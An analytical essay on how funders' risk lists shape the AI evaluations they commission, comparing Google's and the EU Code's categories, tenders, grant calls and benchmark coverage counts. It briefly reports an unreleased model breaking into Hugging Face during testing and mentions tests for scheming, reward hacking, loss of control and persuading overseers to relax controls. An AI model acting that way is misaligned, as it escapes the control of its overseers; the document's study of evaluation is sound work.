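# How a funder's risk taxonomy shapes the AI evaluations it pays others to build

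## Funders, risk categories and paid-for evaluations

An AI evaluation is a procedure that produces evidence about what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which have fixed tasks and scoring so that anyone can run them on many models and compare the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that represents some task or ability. A metric usually reduces performance to a single number. Other evaluations need people to take part while the test runs, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how a model affects human participants.

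Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Third-party evaluators (organisations that test AI models they did not develop) do much of the testing. Their funder may be the developer of the model under test, a government body, a foundation or an industry fund. Anthropic, for example, has funded outside groups to build evaluations, and the EU has put such work out to tender. Funders usually already have a risk taxonomy, a list of risk categories, definitions and often thresholds that an organisation uses to decide what to worry about. Taxonomy propagation occurs when those categories carry over into the tasks, scores and reports of the evaluators a funder pays.

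### Who tests, and why outsiders

OpenAI's account of the outside testing of its o3 model, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), shows a typical division of labour. The US AI Safety Institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. Its British counterpart tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy, and an early version of the safeguards. METR, a nonprofit, measured general autonomous capabilities and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). Pattern Labs tested cyberattack skills, and Apollo Research tested whether the model schemes or deceives strategically. OpenAI said it had sometimes paid private consultants, and that payment did not depend on their findings.

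Developers use outside evaluators partly for their expertise. OpenAI describes its outside partners as specialists in key risk areas and calls the work open-ended, with teams that "apply their own methods". Regulation is another reason. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), which is for developers of the most advanced models, says signatories must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified.

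Under the chapter's definition of "independent external", the evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. These requirements protect the evaluator's conclusions, but an evaluator could meet all of them while testing only for risks that somebody else picked.

### Two lists side by side

Google's list is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds of ability above which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The EU list is the set of "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must consider under the Code's safety chapter.

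| Google, version 3.1 | European Commission, Code of Practice |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | CBRN attacks or accidents |
| Cyber | Cyber offence: large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Misalignment, merged with machine-learning research and development | Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |

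The lists have nearly the same headings, and they were not developed independently. Google has signed the Code, and the Code's drafters took account of "international approaches" when they chose their four risks. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing suggests influence but does not establish who influenced whom.

The details under the headings differ. Google sets its own thresholds, and in April 2026 it added what Google DeepMind (2025) calls Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, places these below the "red lines" for CBRN and misalignment. The Code has no common thresholds, so each signatory writes its own risk tiers. Besides the Code's four named risks, signatories must look for others under five broad headings: public health,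 safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include privacy, discrimination, concentration of power and animal welfare. How many of these additional risks get tested depends on which ones each developer counts as systemic.

The lists also change. Google DeepMind has issued four versions since May 2024, and the latest is the first to merge misalignment with machine-learning research, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of the company's own choosing, while the second, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law. By August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging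 Face breach*, reports two triggers. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Events can therefore force a taxonomy to change, and a test may remain in use after the category it was built for has been changed or dropped.

### From a worry to a number

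A heading such as "harmful manipulation" is a long way from a score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the distance in four levels, adapting a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier:

1. The *background concept* is the whole cloud of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see and count. This is the construct: what the test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score.
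3. The *measurement instrument* is the working apparatus of tasks, annotation guidelines and scoring rules.
4. The *measurement* is the result that comes out.

Systematisation is the step from the first level to the second. Operationalisation is the step from the second to the third, which turns a construct into concrete tasks, scoring rules and thresholds. Wallach and colleagues separate the two because they call for different people. Anyone with a stake in the matter can debate a definition, but few can challenge a scoring script unless they work in machine learning.

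The background concept of manipulation includes lies, flattery, advertising, emotional blackmail, and perhaps a true but frightening fact told at a well-chosen moment. People disagree about whether it includes honest persuasion at all, and nobody can score the concept in this form.

The two lists differ at the second level. Google's definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The Code's definition concerns the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at a large population or at people who take high-stakes decisions, with particular emphasis on long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A chatbot that slightly shifts the views of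 ten million voters is a natural case for the Code's category but arguably falls outside Google's, since nobody's beliefs change substantially. If personal finance is one of Google's identified contexts, a chatbot that talks a pensioner out of their savings could fit Google's definition but not the Code's, because it targets neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker. Under either definition, somebody still has to choose the indicators, which might be movement on an agreement scale, money handed over, or whether the person noticed the attempt.

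A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations that includes human participants. A cheaper design would have a second AI model play the person being manipulated, or have annotators count manipulative phrases in transcripts. With human participants, the designers must decide who takes part, whether the model is instructed to manipulate them, what the comparison group gets, and how long the conversations last, since an influence that takes months will not show up in a ten-minute conversation.

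Evaluators also choose how to report the score. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people talk to a model. Fifty of them move 60 points on a 100-point opinion scale, and the other 950 move one point. The average shift is just under four points, which sounds harmless, but one person in twenty changed their mind drastically. The model would be below a threshold set at an average shift of ten points, but far above one that allows no more than one person in a hundred to move by 50 points.

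A funder's taxonomy enters this sequence near the start, usually as a heading with a sentence or two of definition. The more detail the funder supplies, the more of the later steps the taxonomy shapes. If the funder supplies only the heading, the evaluator fills in the rest, often without writing it down. Wallach and colleagues find that this happens throughout machine learning. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, have only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts as one.

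When a funder also supplies the threat scenarios and thresholds, its risk categories can carry through to the published results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a CBRN chapter that covers threat modelling, assessment against the two kinds of capability level, and then independent external testing. The external testers' work is therefore reported under the developer's category. This does not show whether the testers would have designed different evaluations on their own.

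### Scope, operationalisation and result bias

"Influence" is too blunt a word for what a funder can do to an evaluation. Three separate effects hide in it.

A *scope effect* is a funder's influence on which risks anyone measures at all. Google's framework had no category for manipulation before September 2025, so a group seeking money tied to that framework would have had little reason to propose a manipulation test. Scope effects are hard to see because the evidence for them is the absence of a test. They are also easy to overestimate, because when evaluators test the risks funders list, the money may have steered them, or both may have drawn on the same research community's worries.

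A funder can also influence how a risk is operationalised without choosing the risk itself. Budgets and deadlines do this even when no one intends it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This minimum helps guard against rushed testing, but four working weeks suits a study of single conversations much better than a study of how people slowly become dependent on a chatbot. An evaluator who plans around the minimum will build the single-conversation study.

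*Result bias* is a funder's influence on whether the measured result is in its favour. The simplest way to bias a test of dangerous abilities is weak elicitation, in which testers make little effort to draw the ability out and the model looks safer than it is. The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take payment from, or sell services to, the companies they evaluate.

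A remedy for one of these effects can leave the others untouched. OpenAI's assurance that payment does not depend on findings addresses result bias but not scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a newer arrangement that places assessors from four organisations inside the company. Its protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods address result bias, and a separate protocol covers scoping, where any influence over the question would occur.

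Funders also differ in their motives. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product, or a borrower that pays for its own credit rating, gains from a favorable result. A foundation that fears engineered pandemics gains nothing from false reassurance and wants a true answer to its own question. The work it funds may be excellent and unbiased and still have a very large scope effect. Developers have both motives. They need accurate results to know how much security a model requires, but a reassuring result also removes an obstacle to release.

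### Measurement pluralism

One possible answer to scope effects is to keep several ways of measuring alive. Measurement pluralism is the coexistence of independently designed measures that can disagree about what matters and how a model fares. Put like that, almost any field could claim to have it. It becomes something an outsider can check if it means the following:

- Evaluators actually use more than one category list, and the authors of those lists did not copy them from each other or from a common parent. The Google and EU lists, with their matching headings and legal ties, look weak on this count.
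- Some of the tasks in use trace to no funder's list. Checking this takes records of where a task came from and when, and Eriksson and colleagues report that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom benchmark datasets came about.
- The measures can disagree. Two tests on the same model sometimes support different verdicts, the difference survives repetition (noisy tests disagree all the time), and both verdicts reach the public.

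Wallach and colleagues point out that when two instruments share a systematised concept, conflicting results suggest an error in how it was operationalised. When the concepts also differ, the error may lie in a definition. Five laboratories that each build a test from the Code's definition of manipulation can therefore find errors in one another's tests, but they are much less likely to discover that the definition leaves something out.

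There is still a good case for a shared list. Common categories let a regulator compare results from several developers and let a developer tie a result to a release decision. Such comparisons are extremely difficult without common standards, a complaint that Wallach and colleagues take seriously even though they criticise existing tests. The Code's drafters also see savings in shared methods and infrastructure.

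The case against a shared taxonomy is that everyone who uses it misses the same things, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that recent benchmarks use various risk taxonomies, while the longer-term effects of AI on users' behaviour, work and culture remain poorly measured. It attributes this gap mainly to method, because a benchmark scores a model's immediate output and these effects appear only when people use the technology over time. Adding "effects on work" to a funder's list would not by itself produce a way to measure them.

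## What calls for proposals, tenders and contracts ask evaluators to measure

Most paid evaluations begin with a call for proposals, a tender notice or a contract. The funder writes this document before any results exist and specifies, sometimes in great detail, what it wants measured. These documents are the most direct evidence of how a risk taxonomy shapes the tests a funder orders.

### A developer buys tests of its own levels

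In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations for new evaluations (*A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*). Its first priority was tests of its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy and determine which safety and security measures a model needs, given what it can do. Proposals could address cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy, other national security risks, social manipulation or misalignment.

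Anthropic gave applicants much more instruction under some headings than others. For cybersecurity, it named the stages of an attack it cared about, such as finding vulnerabilities and moving between machines on a network. It set the standard of comparison as sophisticated hacking groups of the kind that threaten critical infrastructure. It also suggested a format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. An applicant who followed these instructions knew what to measure, and much of how to measure it, before starting work. For "other national security risks", by contrast, applicants had to define the threat models themselves and connect them to metrics.

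Anthropic also invited work on societal impacts, separately from the ASL tests. A single entry covered harmful bias, discrimination, over-reliance, dependence, attachment, psychological influence, economic impacts and homogenisation, with no threshold or suggested format for any of them. A group that wanted to study emotional dependence on chatbots had more freedom than one with a hacking test, but probably knew much less about what Anthropic would fund.

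Ten principles of good evaluation applied across the headings. The first was that a test should be difficult enough to be relevant to capabilities at ASL-3 or ASL-4, "and/or human-expert level behavior". Anthropic also wanted tests that run automatically with little set-up, and it preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100, other things being equal. These preferences somewhat favor some risks over others, because a team can write 1,000 virology questions for a computer to mark but can't feasibly run 1,000 six-month studies of people who rely on a chatbot. Anthropic partly made up for this by offering to support uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model.

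Successful applicants would work directly with Anthropic's domain experts, who could "help shape your evaluations for maximum impact". The company had good reason to offer this help. In its experience, when models did well on a safety test, experts usually decided that a high score on that version was not enough to worry them. Outsiders without that experience could waste a year on the wrong test. These conversations are also where evaluators are most likely to replace their own idea of a risk with the funder's.

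Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, months after the call. The new version set firm capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research. Self-replication, which the call had listed among its autonomy tests, went from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation without automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Cyber operations became a subject for investigation with no formal threshold. If a group had designed a self-replication test around the old policy, its result would have triggered a different response under the new one.

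### One lot for each named risk

In 2025, the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, invited bids for technical assistance. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, ties the work to three articles of the Act. Articles 89 and 92 let the AI Office monitor compliance and evaluate models. Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations or restrict a model's availability. A contractor's test could therefore be used as evidence in an enforcement case.

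Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. The division of the money comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* by SamuelK (2025), a procurement adviser who was urging AI safety groups to bid.

| Lot | Budget (€ million) | Place in the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | 1.80 | Named systemic risk |
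| 2. Cyber offence | 2.00 | Named systemic risk |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.80 | Named systemic risk |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | Named systemic risk |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Overlaps the broader headings, such as fundamental rights |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | 1.08 | None: software for testing models as agents |

Each of the first four lots covers one of the Code's four named risks. The newsletter described the lots when the Code had missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 and was still in draft. The Commission had therefore budgeted around these four risks before it published them as risks developers should assess.

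Those four lots receive three quarters of the money. The sociotechnical lot receives 13%, or €1.2 million, to cover bias, discrimination, threats to freedom of speech and risks to health, among others. Budget is a poor measure of concern, since testing weapons-related biology requires expensive specialists and secure handling. Still, the team that wins the sociotechnical lot will have to test some of these subjects only lightly, and it will make choices of scope that the Commission left open.

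The five risk lots share a set of tasks, and the order of the tasks matters:

1. The contractor and the AI Office hold workshops that produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds.
2. The contractor builds new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission.
3. It fits existing public evaluations into the new risk framework.
4. It writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments that use these evaluations.
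5. On request, it carries out more complex work, such as red teaming and uplift studies.
6. It briefs the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods.

The Commission gave each lot a heading but not a finished definition. In the workshops, the Commission and the evaluator together turn "harmful manipulation" into a set of scenarios and numbers. In the scheme that Wallach and colleagues use, this is the step from a background concept to a systematised one. Everything later in the list depends on this step. Even a public benchmark built years earlier for another purpose enters the framework attached to a scenario they chose in the workshop.

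The Commission awarded the contracts around the turn of 2026. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the CBRN lot for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for the manipulation lot. The Irish Times reported in *‘You should freak out’* (2026) that the Commission hired Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and METR for loss of control. The newspaper also found a contract with EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI systems.

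The sociotechnical lot went to a different kind of organisation. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists a consortium of the consultancy, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford, with work running to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so the same firm has assisted with both the Code and the tests that will support enforcement of the Act. This helps keep the two consistent, but the firm may not be well placed to discover that the Code's categories were badly drawn.

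SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the EU, it will integrate its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and build new tests for scenarios that current ones miss. If the EU and the US both use SecureBio's tests and reach the same verdict on a model, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people will have decided what counts as dangerous biological ability.

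### Narrower and wider calls

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran two calls for tests of AI agents, meaning systems that can pursue complex goals with little supervision. The first, in November 2023, was not restricted to catastrophic risks. The second, *Request for Proposals*, closed in April 2025 and was much stricter. In a summary for prospective applicants, Open Philanthropy gave the grant range as $200,000 to $5 million.

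The 2025 rules required a new benchmark to test agents and to measure a capability directly relevant to a global catastrophic risk, which the foundation defined as a potential for enormous harm, such as a threat to billions of lives. The benchmark also had to measure what it claimed to measure, be hard enough to remain useful as models improved, and follow good scientific practice. The capabilities the foundation most wanted tested were automated AI research, rapid mastery of unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberoffence. It would consider others if the applicant could show, with a specific threat model, that a catastrophe would require them.

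The foundation listed Lab-MM, which measures how well a model assists novices in a biology laboratory, as an example of a relevant benchmark. But under the agents-only rule, a new proposal of the same kind would not have qualified as a benchmark, because Lab-MM tests help to humans rather than an agent's abilities. The foundation did invite uplift studies with novices in another part of the call, which funded the science of evaluation more generally.

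A funder's risk list can also change what a term means while the term stays the same. Open Philanthropy classed persuasion as a way of undermining human oversight, so the natural test is whether a model can talk a supervisor into relaxing a control. In the EU's manipulation lot, the concern is persuasion's effect on a population or on people making high-stakes decisions, so the natural test involves voters or officials. A model could do well on one of these persuasion tests and badly on the other.

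The results of the broader 2023 call suggest that a tight specification is not always better. The call funded Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. The UK and US AI safety institutes then used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Open Philanthropy still saw limits in both benchmarks. Cybench, for instance, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability and does not directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities. The 2025 rules were partly a response to that shortcoming.

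British contract notices give much less detail. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set out to "massively increase" its collection of evaluations by funding outside work on "dangerous capabilities", and its parent department records a £2.3 million contract with a company called Smarter Society to administer the fund (DSIT, 2025). DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) covers a £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities UK won against 17 other bids. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The two risk areas appear only in the title. The description mentions only high-quality research and evaluations to support decision-makers, so any detailed specification must be in the contract or in later conversations.

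Developers have also pooled their money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has since published its own report on risk taxonomies. They and philanthropic backers provided more than $10 million to start the fund, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming methods aimed at potentially dangerous capabilities. Pooling weakens the tie between an evaluator and any one developer, which should reduce result bias, but it does little to widen the scope of evaluations when all the contributors worry about the same risks.

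The EU's research programme, Horizon, gave less specific instructions than the tender in its 2025 call for ways to evaluate general-purpose AI. The expected outcomes in Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* include support for the AI Office and new methods for assessing "capabilities and risks", but they don't list which risks. The EU therefore paid for evaluation work under two quite different sets of instructions in the same year. Because the public funder is much the same in both cases, comparing what the Horizon projects and the tender's contractors eventually build would help show how the degree of specification affects the evaluations.

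### Six routes from a list to a test

Taxonomy propagation can happen at several points between the first announcement and the last report. The documents contain examples of six.

- *Eligibility.* The funder decides which proposals it will read. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk condition worked this way, and so does a tender that contractors can enter only through a named lot.
- *Specification.* The funder describes the ability, the threat or the standard of difficulty. Anthropic did this in detail for hacking and hardly at all for societal impacts.
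- *Revision with the funder's staff.* The proposal changes in conversation. Anthropic offered its domain experts, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that they could "clarify and evolve the proposal in dialogue with the grant investigator". Drafts from before and after such conversations would be excellent evidence, but funders rarely publish them.
- *Acceptance.* The funder decides whether the finished work is good enough, and in what form it wants the results. The EU's reporting template belongs here, because a finding that fits none of its boxes is easy to leave out.
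- *Ownership.* The funder decides who may see and run the test. The Commission's new tools will be private to it, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions. It also makes it harder for an outside scientist to find out that the questions are bad.
- *Reuse.* Somebody fits an existing test into a new list. Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test both travelled this way, from the setting in which their builders made them to a government's assessment.

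Reuse of existing tests makes it harder to detect a funder's influence on test design. If every test in a government's report fits one of the government's categories, the government could have shaped the tests, but an official could equally have sorted existing tests into those categories afterwards. Only the date and origin of each task can distinguish between these explanations.

Evaluators also influence funders, and in a field this small it is often unclear whose taxonomy is spreading. Anthropic referred applicants to METR's public task suite when it described the autonomy tests it wanted, so METR's earlier work became part of the instructions to other evaluators. Open Philanthropy thanked several people for comments on drafts of its call, including Geoffrey Irving of AISI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI. According to Find a Tender, the UK's public procurement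 site, AISI hired SaferAI for about £64,000 to review its risk assessment methods. SaferAI is also a partner in the EU's CBRN consortium.

Funders also draw on each other's work. Open Philanthropy recommended AISI's past request for evaluations as useful background, and both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic encouraged applicants to use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. With shared software, an evaluator can write a test once and several organisations can run it. But it also makes tests that the software handles well cheaper than those it handles badly.

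### Why an honest evaluator shifts its effort

People can follow any of these routes without cheating or even changing their minds about what matters. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores raises those scores but spends less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

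In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, t₁ and t₂. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α₁ for measured results on task 1 and α₂ for task 2. The worker increases effort on each task until the personal cost of one more unit equals the bonus rate for that task. The key assumption is that effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, because the worker has less time and energy left. Raising α₁ then increases t₁ and reduces t₂, even if α₂ stays the same. Holmström and Milgrom also allow for people who do some work on both tasks without a bonus because they like it or think it worthwhile.

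Suppose an evaluation group has ten weeks to divide between two risks it cares about equally, only one of which is on the funder's list. The group values its first week on either risk at 12 points, the second at 11, the third at 10, and so on, because it does the most useful work first. Without any reward, it spends five weeks on each. The funder then adds a reward for each week spent on the listed risk, either money or a better chance of winning the next contract.

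| Reward per listed week | Weeks on listed risk | Weeks on unlisted risk | Value of the work by the group's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 4 points | 7 | 3 | 96 |
| 10 points | 10 | 0 | 75 |

With a modest reward, the total value of the group's work hardly changes, but the group gives the unlisted risk two fifths less attention. With a large reward, it stops working on that risk altogether. The group reports honestly in both cases, and an auditor who checked each test for bias would find nothing wrong.

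This result assumes that the group has a fixed ten weeks. Suppose instead that the grant lets it hire people for six extra weeks of work on the listed risk, but offers no other reward. With sixteen weeks in total, the group can count the six funded weeks towards the listed risk, move some of its own time to the other risk, and spend eight weeks on each. The grant has then increased work on a risk the funder never mentioned. Which case is more realistic depends on whether funders can increase the number of evaluators or only compete for existing ones.

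For now, qualified people look scarce. Anthropic found that strong evaluations take subject expertise, coding skill and AI experience, a combination it called really unique, and it saw demand for evaluations outpacing supply. The same few names also recur across the contracts. But steady funding over several years should increase the number of trained people, which would make the second explanation more plausible.

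Two of Holmström and Milgrom's remedies are of some use here. An employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, which here would mean giving an evaluator general support instead of paying for a particular test. An employer can also group hard-to-measure tasks into a separate job, so that they do not compete with easily measured ones for the same person's time. The EU's sociotechnical lot does something close to this. Technopolis and its partners are not paid for virology questions, so they have no financial reason to favour them over work on discrimination. Within that lot, a risk that is easy to score can still take time away from one that is harder to score.

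### The funders' case

Funders have good grounds to reply that money for evaluation is scarce and should buy answers that somebody will act on. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The tender comes to about €3 million a year if the work lasts three years. A public body with that staff and budget cannot commission a test of everything that might go wrong.

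AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Before spending limited time and expertise, evaluators should establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light testing and go deeper only where they find a signal. By this standard, a test has no practical value if every possible score would lead to the same action.

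A risk taxonomy with thresholds makes such decisions possible. Anthropic's levels link a capability to a required set of protections, so a test of that capability helps determine what the company must do. The EU's scenarios and thresholds serve the same purpose, because a regulator who wants to restrict a model needs to show that it presents a recognised risk to a particular degree. Open Philanthropy similarly argued for preferring tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general precursors, since a model that scores highly in general programming may still pose very little danger, unlike one that scores highly on the hardest step of a cyberattack.

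Testing also burdens the developers whose models are tested. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre address this problem in a paper in *Science*. Introducing the paper in *New paper in Science* (2026), the European Commission asks how evaluations can provide information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A short list of agreed risks is one way to keep that burden reasonable.

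The argument is weak because the decisions a test can inform depend on which risks already have thresholds. A capability test can affect a release decision because somebody put that capability in a framework and gave it a threshold. Most frameworks have no threshold for emotional dependence on chatbots, so a test of it fails the French institute's criterion because no score would change the next step. But without tests, nobody gathers the evidence that might justify a threshold. A funder who follows the criterion strictly will keep refining measurements of the risks already on its list and will learn about the others from accidents.

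Some critics doubt that even the favoured tests inform decisions. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's summary wrote that nobody could draw decision-relevant conclusions from evaluations like Cybench, and called developers' safety frameworks "safety-washing". The post's author replied that developers were not the main audience, and that the tests were useful though imperfect proxies that already informed company policies and governance proposals. The author also conceded that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. If the commenter is right, funders who issue narrow calls give up breadth and gain little in return.

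A funder could reasonably accept most of the case for decision-relevance and still reserve part of the budget for evaluations that do not meet that criterion. The 2023 call did roughly that, and two governments found uses for the results. One success does not show how large that part should be, but it suggests that a funder is not always the best judge of which tests someone will need.

### What evaluators would have built otherwise

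When an evaluator's tests match a funder's list of risks, the funder may have sought out people who were already doing that work. SecureBio had its Virology Capabilities Test before the Commission chose it, and an organisation that exists to assess biological threats would presumably have kept building biological tests without the contract.

The size of the effect probably varies a lot between evaluators. METR gets only a small part of its income from its EU contract on loss of control. It takes no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models, and it says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists many payers, including the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind and the foundation Sentinel Bio. Either group could probably turn down a badly conceived test. A consultancy that assembles a team to answer a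 tender has less freedom to refuse, because neither the team nor the test would exist without the tender.

Funding documents almost never record the alternatives to the winning choice. To find out what the money changed, a researcher would need the evaluators' plans from before a call opened, their first drafts, and the proposals that failed. The UK contract for cyber and autonomous capabilities had 17 losing bids. If most of those bidders went on to build similar tests with other money, the contract affected who did the work and how soon, but not what the field measured. If they instead moved to whatever the next funder wanted, funders' risk lists have much more influence over what gets measured.

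## Counts of which risks existing evaluations cover

Funding documents show what a funder asked for, but not what evaluators as a whole have built. Several research teams have tried to find that out by sorting existing evaluations into risk categories and counting them. The counts depend so much on the categories a team chooses that one team can find plenty of testing where another finds almost none.

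### Reporting on seven social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for public reporting on seven subjects, from bias to the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published with a new model, plus 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored the reporting on each subject for detail, from 0 to 3. A report gets 0 if it leaves the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. A high score means the report describes an evaluation fully, but the evaluation itself could still be bad.

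Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' own reporting averaged 0.77. The developers' figure seems to include results they published after release, since their release reports mostly score lower: 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for both companies and nonprofits, and 0.36 for government bodies.

The way the data are structured widens the gap between developers and outside evaluators. Developers get a score on all seven subjects for every release, including a 0 for any subject they don't mention. Outside evaluators are scored only on the subjects they chose to study, so a university group that tests a model for bias but not energy use does not get a 0 for energy. Developers average just 0.12 on labour because only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) mention it. Those 15 average about 1.5.

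| Subject | Release reports that omit it | Results from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Each outside result covers one model, so a study of ten models adds ten results. Sensitive content accounts for half of the total. Labour has no outside results. A grant alone would probably not change that, because outsiders depend on the developer to disclose how many labellers it used and in which countries.

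Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers about why some subjects get more attention. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on toxic output because it is already in their corporate risk model, whereas bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. A third said that people know more about how to measure sensitive content.

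Developers' environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Difficulty of measurement can't explain the drop, because they had already shown that they could do this reporting. An interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". These accounts suggest that the risks a developer worries about can change without any edit to its published framework. But ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they concern what developers report about their own models, which may differ from what they pay outsiders to test.

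### Six benchmarks and the EU's categories

In 2025, another group of researchers sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into the categories of the draft EU Code. The draft listed 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as hacking) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact). Experts labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers then tested three AI models on those questions and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

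| Category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
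| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
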